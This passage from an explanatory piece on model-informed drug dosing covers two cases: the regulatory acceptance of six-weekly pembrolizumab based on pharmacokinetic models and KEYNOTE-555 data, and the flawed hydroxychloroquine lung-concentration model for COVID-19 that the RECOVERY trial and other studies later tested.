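In early March 2019, the European Medicines Agency's committee recommended the six-week schedule for every use of pembrolizumab as a single drug, according to OncLive's *EU Panel Backs Extended Pembrolizumab Dosing Schedule for Single-Agent Indications*. The trial that would measure the new schedule, part of the KEYNOTE-555 study, began screening patients only in May, so the committee had no measurements from it and relied on the model and on the trials of other schedules.

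The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) turned down the six-week schedule in February 2020. A cancer doctor mentions the refusal in *Are there circumstances where you would recommend every 6 week dosing schedule*, a question on theMednet, a forum for physicians. The FDA had no general objection to model-based evidence, since it had already accepted such an argument for a similar antibody, nivolumab. *Extended-Interval Dosing Strategy of Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Lung Cancer* (Sehgal, Costa and Rangachari, 2020) describes that case. A model based on 3,817 patients predicted that changing from 3 mg/kg every two weeks to 480 mg every four weeks would leave the average drug level about the same, lower the trough by 16% and raise the peak by 45%.

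Targeted Oncology's *FDA Approves Every-6-Week Pembrolizumab Dosage* (2020) reports that Merck applied again in April 2020. The FDA approved the schedule for all adult uses on 28 April. According to ecancer's *FDA approves new dosing regimen for pembrolizumab*, the approval was based on the model and the exposure-response analyses, supported by early results from KEYNOTE-555. These measurements probably persuaded the FDA, since the modelling argument was not new. The pandemic may also have influenced the decision. In American Health & Drug Benefits' *FDA Approves New 400 mg Every 6 Weeks Dosing Regimen of Keytruda*, Merck's chief medical officer stressed the value of fewer clinic visits.

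The early results came from few patients. CancerNetwork's *Interim Data from KEYNOTE-555 Cohort B Demonstrate Benefit of Alternative Dosing Regimen* reports that only 37 had complete drug-level measurements for the first cycle. The ASCO Post's *KEYNOTE-555 Supports 6-Week Pembrolizumab Dosing Schedule in Melanoma* reports that tumours shrank enough to count as a response in 38.6% of the first 44 patients, compared with 35.1% of about 1,200 patients in earlier trials. The 95% confidence interval for the 38.6% figure ran from 24% to 55%, so the data could not rule out a response rate about a third lower than in the earlier trials.

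The early drug levels were more informative about safety. Healio's *Alternative pembrolizumab dosing schedule safe, effective in metastatic melanoma* (2020) gives an average peak of 136 µg/mL after a 400 mg infusion, compared with 220 µg/mL on 10 mg/kg every two weeks, a level patients had already tolerated.

The FDA granted only accelerated approval, which lets patients have a treatment while the company gathers more evidence. The ASCO Post's *FDA Approves New Pembrolizumab Dosing Regimen* notes that continued approval could depend on further confirmation. Europe had accepted the schedule before anyone measured it in patients, whereas the FDA approved it only after seeing initial patient data.

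### The measured levels

KEYNOTE-555 tested the prediction on all 101 patients, who had advanced melanoma and received 400 mg every six weeks. Doctors took blood before infusions, at the end of the infusion in the first and fourth cycles, and about three weeks into those two cycles. These samples covered the second half of the interval, when a patient on an older schedule would already have received another dose. The simulations were public in 2018, before the trial began, so nobody could have adjusted the model to fit these patients.

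Cohen and colleagues report that the measured levels fell within the model's 90% prediction intervals in the first cycle and at steady state. They also compare the average levels with those on other schedules. The table shows their steady-state figures alongside the rough one-compartment calculation.

| Six-week schedule compared with | Rough calculation | Measured in KEYNOTE-555 |
|---|---|---|
| Trough on 200 mg every three weeks | 33% lower | 22% lower |
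| Trough on 2 mg/kg every three weeks | 5% lower | 4% higher |
| Peak on 10 mg/kg every two weeks | 72% lower | 65% lower |

Even the crude calculation gets the pattern right, which suggests that the prediction depended little on the model's details. The troughs it predicts are somewhat too low, probably because the real antibody moves between blood and tissues and its level declines more slowly late in the interval.

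The first peak is easy for any model to predict. For a 70 kg patient, 10 mg/kg is 700 mg, so a first dose of 400 mg should produce a peak 43% lower, and the measured difference was 42%. Straight after an infusion, nearly all of the drug is still in the plasma, so the peak depends on the dose and the plasma volume but hardly on the schedule. The trough after six weeks is a much better test of whether a model can predict the effect of the longer interval.

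The steady-state troughs are weaker evidence than the first-cycle levels. Cohen and colleagues had peak or trough levels from all 101 patients in the first cycle but from only 73 in the fourth. Most patients who stopped treatment did so because their cancer progressed, and such patients may clear the drug faster, so the remaining 73 could have had higher troughs than the whole group would have had. The agreement in the first cycle does not have this problem because few patients had left by then.

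It is also unclear whether the comparison values were measured. The paper's results section describes the levels on the older schedules as observed, but according to its methods section, the researchers simulated them with the reference population. If the methods section is right, the 22% is a difference between measured levels on one schedule and predicted levels on another. The paper also doesn't report how many of the measurements fell inside the 90% intervals.

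Of the 101 patients, 51 responded to treatment (50.5%, 95% interval 40.4% to 60.6%). Response rates in earlier trials of pembrolizumab for untreated melanoma ranged from 39.4% to 45%. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that the new schedule works better, and fewer of their patients had the most dangerous pattern of spread (38.6%, compared with 63.6% to 72% in the earlier trials). Treatment caused severe side effects in 12.9% of patients, compared with 17.7% in a large pooled analysis of the older schedules.

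The trial had no comparison group, so it could have detected a severe loss of benefit but not a modest one. Ruling out a drop of 10 percentage points from a response rate of 40% would take a randomised trial of about 750 patients, by the usual formula with 80% power. The response rate is also weak evidence that the predicted drug levels were accurate, because the exposure-response relation is flat. If the trough had been 40% lower than predicted, roughly as many patients might still have responded.

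### The US criteria

The FDA turned its experience with this class of antibodies into general rules in FDA's *Pharmacokinetic-Based Criteria for Supporting Alternative Dosing Regimens* (2022). They cover antibodies that block PD-1 or its partner PD-L1. A company can support a new schedule with a population model if the simulations meet these limits:

| Quantity (geometric mean) | Permitted change from the reference schedule |
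|---|---|
| Exposure, or average level | at most 20% lower |
| Trough | at most 20% lower |
| Steady-state peak | at most 25% higher, unless clinical evidence shows that a higher peak is safe |

The company must compare exposure over a period that fits both schedules, which is six weeks when doses are given every three weeks and every six. The limits on exposure and trough guard against a loss of benefit, and the limit on the peak guards against side effects. Sehgal and colleagues describe the same reasoning in the nivolumab analysis. The guidance does not explain why the limits are 20% and 25%. They match the 80% to 125% range that regulators use to judge whether a generic drug is equivalent to the original, but nothing about PD-1 makes 20% the point at which a fall in exposure becomes dangerous.

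The reference schedule is the one that established the drug's benefit in the trials behind its first approval. For pembrolizumab that was 2 mg/kg every three weeks, and the measured steady-state trough on the six-week schedule was 4% higher. The trough was 22% lower than on 200 mg every three weeks, so it would have narrowly missed the limit if that had been the reference. By the rough calculation, the six-week peak is 90% higher than on 2 mg/kg and 33% higher than on 200 mg. Both increases exceed the permitted 25%, so pembrolizumab would need the exception for doses already shown to be safe. It easily qualifies because of the patients who took 10 mg/kg every two weeks.

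All three limits apply to averages, and a longer interval affects some patients more than others. A patient in whom the drug has a half-life of two weeks instead of three would have a trough of 109 mg on 200 mg every three weeks and 57 mg on 400 mg every six weeks, a fall of 48%. A company could therefore meet the limits even if the patients who clear the drug fastest had much lower troughs than before. This is acceptable for most patients because the exposure-response relation is flat, but the evidence is weakest for those whose exposure falls below the tested range.

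When a schedule does not meet the limits, the FDA may want a clinical study of its benefit or safety. The agency also expects the model to include data from all the patient groups that will receive the drug, over a wide range of schedules. The 2022 criteria do not cover other drugs or a change from infusion to injection under the skin. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the FDA planned separate guidance on new schedules and routes for proteins that contain an Fc region, the stem of an antibody, which would cover a much wider group than the PD-1 drugs.

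### The same claim from a neural or hybrid model

The 2022 criteria are written for population models, but they are recommendations, and the FDA allows companies to propose another method. A company could in principle submit a neural ODE that predicts the same quantities (exposure, trough and peak), but the company would have to justify the model under more general rules.

The main one is M15, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) lists artificial intelligence and machine learning among the methods it covers. ICH's regulatory members adopted the text on 29 January 2026, and it took effect in the European Union on 23 July. The FDA published it as final, non-binding guidance on 3 June, with a notice titled *M15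 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026).

Under M15, a company states the question the model should answer and exactly how the model will be used. It then rates the model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision as low, medium or high. Together these ratings give the model risk, and a higher risk calls for more thorough testing. When the model is the only support for a decision, its influence is normally high. By that standard, Merck's model had more influence in Europe in 2019 than in the United States in April 2020, when the FDA also had measurements from patients. The consequence rating combines severity with likelihood. Undertreating a cancer is severe, but the flat exposure-response relation makes a small error less likely to cause undertreatment.

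Under M15, the company should also show that the model's structure agrees with what is known about the drug and the body, justify each important assumption, and consider alternatives. The simulations should account for uncertainty in the assumptions as well as in the parameters. The guideline describes overfitting as a particular concern with machine learning.

The company could fairly easily meet the requirement on structure with a hybrid that keeps the compartment equations, such as Janssen and colleagues' deep compartment model. It could explain the equations as Merck did and limit the discussion of machine learning to how the network estimates clearances and volumes. With an unconstrained neural ODE, it would have to show that the learned rates of change are plausible at every drug level the new schedule reaches. It would also need to retrain the network several times. If the retrained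 networks predicted similar results for three-week dosing but different six-week troughs, just as the equally good fluorouracil models predicted different peaks after a rapid injection, the prediction interval would need to include that variation.

M15 encourages external validation, meaning a test on independent data, which can be essential when the risk is high. A company could satisfy the wording by testing its model on new patients who received the old schedule, but such a test would miss most of the failures in the earlier cases. To close this gap, a regulator could use another part of the guideline, which calls for data and a model that are adequate for each intended use. For an untried schedule, this can reasonably be read as requiring a test across schedules.

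The FDA also published draft guidance specifically for AI, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), on 7 January 2025. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry on What Information to Provide* (2025) explains that the draft proposes seven steps for establishing whether a model's output is credible for a specific use. The company defines the question, defines the model's role, assesses the risk, plans the tests, carries them out, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate. Because each assessment covers one use, a network that had proved reliable for adjusting doses every three weeks would need a new assessment before it could support a six-week schedule.

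In late 2026 this guidance was still a draft. It is not among the final documents in FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which runs to 20 October, and FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still describes it as a draft. A final version may have a different title, because US agencies now write "super intelligence" for AI under an executive order (FDA, 2026). Applicants have used AI without final rules, and the FDA counted more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. In January 2026 it published ten general principles for such work, developed with its European counterpart.

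Merck could have used pembrolizumab's own trials to run a demanding test of a neural model before any patient tried the six-week schedule. It could have trained the network only on patients who received 10 mg/kg every two weeks, then predicted drug levels in those who received the same dose every three weeks. A network that had learned only the two-week pattern would probably get the trough wrong. Going from three weeks to six is a larger step, so even if a network passed, there would still need to be a reason to trust its predictions for the last three weeks. Merck's own model provided such a reason because its equations describe the same decline in drug levels whether or not another dose interrupts it.

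## Hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19: predicted concentrations and a missing effect

In early 2020, doctors needed a schedule for treating COVID-19 with hydroxychloroquine, a drug for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, before anyone knew whether the drug worked against COVID-19. Researchers in Beijing devised one in less than a week, using a model built from known physiology and laboratory measurements. The model had no neural network, so the case tests how well mechanism alone can predict the results of a new schedule.

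### A model made of organs

A physiologically based model is a compartment model whose compartments are real organs, connected by the blood that flows through them. In the simplest version, the equation for the lungs is

V × dC_lung/dt = Q × (C_blood − C_lung/K).

V is the volume of the lungs, Q is the blood flow through them, and C_blood is the drug concentration in the arriving blood. K, the partition coefficient, is the ratio of lung to blood concentration when drug enters and leaves the lungs at the same rate. If K is 50, the lungs keep taking up drug until their concentration is 50 times that of the blood.

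Organ volumes and blood flows come from physiology, and values such as K often come from animal data. The modeller can therefore simulate a schedule before any patient has taken it and predict concentrations in organs that doctors cannot easily sample. Because the equations are the same for every schedule, the timing of past doses cannot be learned as if it were a property of the drug, as happened with some neural ODEs. But if K is wrong, the predicted lung concentration is wrong on every schedule. Blood samples would hardly reveal the error, because the lungs hold only a small share of the drug in the body.

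### Five days of tablets

In *In Vitro Antiviral Activity and Projection of Optimized Dosing Design of Hydroxychloroquine*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2020) first measured the EC50 of hydroxychloroquine and a related drug, chloroquine, in infected Vero cells, a laboratory line of monkey kidney cells. The EC50 is the concentration in the surrounding fluid that produces half the maximum antiviral effect. It was 0.72 micromoles per litre (µM), or about 0.24 mg/L, for hydroxychloroquine and 5.47 µM for chloroquine.

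They then simulated five schedules and recommended 400 mg of hydroxychloroquine twice on the first day, followed by 200 mg twice a day for four days. The first doses had to be larger because the body takes weeks to eliminate the drug. With a half-life of 20 days, the drug would take 20 days of constant daily dosing to reach half its final concentration.

Across the five schedules, the predicted lung concentration just before a dose was between 15.1 and 121.7 µM, which is 21 to 169 times the EC50. By the formula C/(C₅₀ + C) from the opening section, the drug would have 95% to 99% of its maximum effect at these concentrations. Even if the lung concentration were ten times lower than predicted, the drug would still have most of that effect.

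### From the tablet to the virus

The step from dose to blood concentration was the soundest part of the prediction. In an FDA assessment, *Office of Clinical Pharmacology Consult Review*, Bergman, Fan and colleagues (2020) note that the agency's modellers had independently verified the predicted plasma levels. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2020) report in *Reply to Wolowich and Kwon* that the half-life was about 20 days in their simulation but about 40 in clinical studies. This difference hardly matters over a short course. By a one-compartment calculation, 84% of a dose remains after five days with the shorter half-life and 92% with the longer.

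Other groups made larger errors at this step. Blood cells take up so much hydroxychloroquine that its concentration in whole blood is about seven times that in plasma. In a 2009 study, researchers spun their blood samples too slowly to remove the platelets, so their "plasma" levels were as high as the whole-blood levels in other studies. Bergman and colleagues found that several proposals for COVID-19 dosing relied on the model from that study.

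No human measurements supported the step from blood to lung concentrations. Yao and colleagues took the lung-to-plasma ratio from rats given chloroquine and assumed that hydroxychloroquine would behave the same way in people. In the rats, the ratio rose from 11 one hour after a dose to 547 a week later. Zhang and colleagues defend the choice by citing an average ratio of about 210 in mice and an unpublished figure of about 200 in monkeys. These values make a high total concentration in human lungs plausible, but they don't establish a specific value.

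A high total concentration does not mean that much of the drug is free to act. Hydroxychloroquine crosses cell membranes only when it carries no electric charge. In an acidic space it picks up hydrogen ions, becomes charged and cannot get back out. Cells contain many such spaces, including the lysosomes, where they break down waste. The uncharged fraction at a given pH is

1 / (1 + 10^(9.67 − pH) + 10^(17.94 − 2 × pH)),

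where the constants come from the drug's two acidity values, 9.67 and 8.27. At the pH of blood, 7.4, about one molecule in 1,600 is uncharged. At pH 5, which is typical of a lysosome, it is about one in 87 million. Uncharged molecules spread until their concentration is equal on both sides of the membrane, so the total concentration inside the lysosome would be about 56,000 times that outside. If lysosomes filled 1% of the lung, they alone would raise its total concentration to more than 500 times the free concentration in plasma. (The real build-up is smaller, because the drug makes lysosomes less acidic.)

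Yao and colleagues estimated free drug in the lungs by multiplying total lung drug by 0.5, the unbound fraction in plasma. This treats half of the drug in the lungs as free, although most of it is probably trapped. Wolowich and Kwon (2020) made a similar objection in *Simulation of Drug in the Lung Can Be Misleading*. Their simulation put the concentration in lung lysosomes above 20,000 µM for most of the course, and they note that nobody knew whether drug held there could act on the virus.

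The last step, from laboratory cells to patients, depended on an uncertain EC50. Yao and colleagues measured 6.14 µM after 24 hours and 0.72 µM after 48. Another Chinese laboratory found values between 4.06 and 17.31 µM, depending on how much virus it added. Using 0.72 µM therefore gave the most favourable ratio available. The type of cell also matters. Kolli, Calvino-Martin and Hoeng (2022), who worked for the tobacco company Philip Morris, calculated in *Translational Modeling of Chloroquine and Hydroxychloroquine Dosimetry in Human Airways* that human airway cells need higher concentrations than cell lines for similar changes inside the cell.

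### The trapped drug on both sides

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting hydroxychloroquine in vitro antiviral activity to in vivo concentration*, identified a mismatch between the last two steps. Yao and colleagues had compared the drug's concentration inside and around lung cells with the EC50, which describes only the fluid around the laboratory cells. Those laboratory cells also trap the drug, so the concentration inside them is far higher.

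Write C for the free concentration in plasma, which should be close to the free concentration in the fluid around lung cells. Suppose that cells accumulate the drug by the same factor, K, in the lung and in the laboratory. A comparison inside the cells gives

(K × C) / (K × EC50) = C / EC50,

which is the same as a comparison outside them. Yao and colleagues' ratio was in effect K × C / EC50, so it was too large by a factor of K. Fan and colleagues recalculated it using the plasma levels from Yao and colleagues' own model:

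| Concentration before a dose | Level (µM) | Ratio to EC50 of 0.72 µM | Ratio to EC50 of 4.51 µM |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Free" lung level (Yao and colleagues) | 15.1–121.7 | 21–169 | 3.3–27 |
| Free plasma level (Fan and colleagues) | 0.077–0.244 | 0.11–0.34 | 0.017–0.054 |

On the fifth day of the recommended schedule, the free plasma level before a dose is 0.145 µM. By the same formula as before, the effect is about 17% of the maximum if the EC50 is 0.72 µM and 3% if it is 4.51 µM. If levels rise in proportion to the dose, reaching the lower EC50 would take five times the recommended dose, or 2,000 mg a day, and reaching the higher one would take about 12,000 mg a day. Hydroxychloroquine can disturb the heart's rhythm, and Fan and colleagues concluded that no safe oral schedule was likely to have an antiviral effect.

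One could reasonably object that the drug inside cells should count, because the virus multiplies there. Fan and colleagues answer that the EC50 would then also have to be an intracellular figure, which brings back the second K. Their calculation assumes that lung cells and Vero cells accumulate the drug about equally. The ratio could exceed 1 if lung cells accumulated 20 times as much as Vero cells and the trapped drug was what stopped the virus. But that would need evidence, and the original comparison had left out accumulation in the laboratory cells.

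In *Improving our confidence in a model-based approach to dose selection*, Arnold and Buckner reran the model with several lung-to-plasma ratios. The ratio was uncertain, but varying it could not reveal an error in how the model used it. According to Bergman and colleagues, Arnold and Buckner kept the model's assumption that half of the lung drug was free, and with a ratio of 220 they again found lung levels well above the EC50.

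### The modellers' reply

Yao's group denied that they had predicted a benefit. Zhang and colleagues wrote that they had concluded only that hydroxychloroquine was more potent than chloroquine in laboratory cells. They added that only trials could confirm whether it worked. Two other critics had raised the same mismatch as Fan and colleagues. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) replied in *Response to Jia and Wang* that they had used the ratios to compare the two drugs. A Chinese study had reported that chloroquine worked at 500 mg twice a day, and they looked for a hydroxychloroquine schedule that would do at least as well. By their calculation, the recommended schedule was three times as potent.

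This defence is stronger than it may seem. If both drugs accumulate in the lungs and in laboratory cells to a similar degree, K appears in both ratios and cancels when one is divided by the other. The comparison can then be right even if both lung concentrations are wrong by a factor of several hundred.

However, the comparison then depends entirely on whether chloroquine works. In the study behind it, ten patients took chloroquine and twelve took two HIV drugs. All ten chloroquine patients tested negative for the virus by day 13, and eleven of the other twelve by day 14. There was no untreated group, so most of these patients might have cleared the virus just as quickly without either treatment. If chloroquine did nothing, a schedule three times as potent would also do nothing. Fan and colleagues calculated chloroquine concentrations of 0.03 to 0.89 times its EC50, so chloroquine too was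 probably below an effective level.

### RECOVERY and the US authorisation

RECOVERY, a trial of COVID-19 treatments in 176 British hospitals, gave a much larger dose. The schedule was 800 mg at the start and again after six hours, then 400 mg at 12 hours and every 12 hours for the next nine days, or until the patient left hospital (Horby, Mafham and colleagues, 2020). The full course was about 9,200 mg, compared with 2,400 mg on Yao and colleagues' schedule.

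The researchers also chose this schedule with a pharmacokinetic model. They aimed for plasma levels as high as was safe, near the top of the range in people who take the drug long term for rheumatoid arthritis. Their target was Yao and colleagues' EC50 of 0.72 µM, scaled to whole blood, and they assumed that levels inside the cells lining the airways would follow those in blood. The larger dose reduced the risk of underdosing, but the target still came from the same laboratory experiment.

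RECOVERY randomly assigned 1,561 patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,155 to usual care alone.

| Outcome within 28 days | Hydroxychloroquine | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Died | 27.0% (421) | 25.0% (790) |
| Left hospital alive | 59.6% | 62.9% |
| Died or needed a ventilator, among those not on one at the start | 30.7% | 26.9% |

The death rate was 1.09 times as high with hydroxychloroquine as without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.23. The interval rules out a reduction in the death rate of more than about 3%. The trial stopped enrolling patients for this comparison on 5 June 2020.

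The trial found no sign that starting treatment earlier in hospital helped. Among patients who had had symptoms for a week or less, 28.5% died with hydroxychloroquine and 26.6% without it. This comparison matters because an antiviral drug might fail if treatment starts too late, and half of all the patients had had symptoms for at least nine days. The trial did not cover prevention or mild illness at home.

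The FDA had authorised emergency use on 28 March 2020 for hospital patients who could not join a trial. The suggested dose was 800 mg on the first day and 400 mg a day for four to seven days. According to Bergman and colleagues, the FDA based this dose partly on Yao and colleagues' simulations, which appeared to predict enough antiviral activity in the lungs. The agency had also considered a report on 100 patients in China and a French study of 20, in which treated patients seemed to clear the virus faster.

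On 15 June, the FDA (2020) revoked the authorisation. It accepted its scientists' finding that the suggested doses were unlikely to have an antiviral effect. It also cited the large trial that had found no benefit, treatment guidelines that advised against using the drug outside trials, and other studies that had not consistently reproduced the faster clearance of the virus. Reports of serious heart problems, and of a blood disorder that reduces the supply of oxygen, had made the risks look larger.

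The best evidence on viral clearance came from a Chinese trial with 150 patients. Half of them took 1,200 mg a day for three days and then 800 mg a day. After the first day, this was at least twice the daily dose in Yao and colleagues' schedule. The median time to a negative test was eight days with the drug and seven without it. This trial measured the effect that the model's lung concentrations were supposed to have more directly than RECOVERY did, because RECOVERY measured deaths, which depend on much besides the virus. If those concentrations had been 21 to 169 times an effective level, treated patients should have cleared the virus sooner.

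### The levels in treated patients

RECOVERY collected no laboratory measurements, so we cannot tell from its results whether patients reached the planned levels. *Recent Clinical and Preclinical Studies of Hydroxychloroquine on RNA Viruses*, a systematic review, cites a study of COVID-19 patients who took 600 mg a day and had a mean blood level of 0.46 (almost certainly in mg/L, though the review misprints the unit).

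The measured whole-blood level of 0.46 mg/L is 1.37 µM. Dividing by 7.2 gives the plasma level, and halving that gives the unbound level, about 0.095 µM. On the third day of Yao and colleagues' schedule, after a total of 1,600 mg, the predicted unbound level varies between 0.109 and 0.134 µM. A patient on 600 mg a day would have taken 1,800 mg by then. The measured level is a little lower than predicted but of the same order of magnitude. The comparison is rough because levels keep rising during treatment and depend on when the clinic takes blood.

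Plasma and whole-blood concentrations are easy to confuse. The review compares the same measurement, 0.46 mg/L in whole blood, with a threshold of 0.48 mg/L that appears to be for plasma, since it is the EC50 of 0.24 mg/L doubled to allow for protein binding. The equivalent threshold in whole blood is about 3.5 mg/L, so the patients reached only 13% of it, although the review's comparison makes them look close to an effective level.

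### Two separate predictions

Yao and colleagues' model predicted plasma concentrations reasonably well. Its prediction for the lungs remained unchecked in people, and the benefit that many readers inferred from it did not appear. Accurate plasma predictions were no evidence for that benefit, because blood samples provide information only about C in the formula for the effect. The measured levels would be the same whether C₅₀ were 0.72 or 17 µM, or even if the drug had no effect on the virus in patients at any concentration.

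Accurate predictions of blood levels only keep the argument for a benefit possible. A failed prediction would have been more informative, because plasma levels at a hundredth of those expected would have removed the first step in that argument.

For pembrolizumab, trials had already established the benefit and a flat relation between exposure and response, so justifying the new schedule mostly required accurate predictions of drug levels. The trastuzumab emtansine model had at least learned the drug's effect on platelets from patients' blood counts. For hydroxychloroquine, the estimate of the drug's effect came from monkey cells in a dish, and a neural network could not have improved it without reliable data on how the drug affected the virus in patients.

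Patient data do not help a model much if they come from a weak study. Bergman and colleagues reviewed another model, which took the drug's effect from a non-randomized French study. The model predicted that more than 400 mg twice a day for at least five days would rapidly reduce the amount of virus. The Chinese trial of 150 patients used doses close to these and did not find that the drug cleared the virus faster.

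Animal experiments could have tested several of the weak steps together, because an infected animal's lungs are living tissue that takes up and traps the drug. Horby and colleagues cite small studies in hamsters and macaques in which hydroxychloroquine neither prevented nor reduced the infection. These studies measured the drug's effect on infection, which blood levels don't show, although the results may not hold in people.

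The original simulation was still useful to doctors in China, who planned to test the drug and needed a dose at once. It provided a dose within the range already approved for other diseases. This use required it to predict safe and reasonable blood levels, which it did. The US authorisation used the same simulation as part of the case for treating patients outside trials, which also required the predicted effect to be right.
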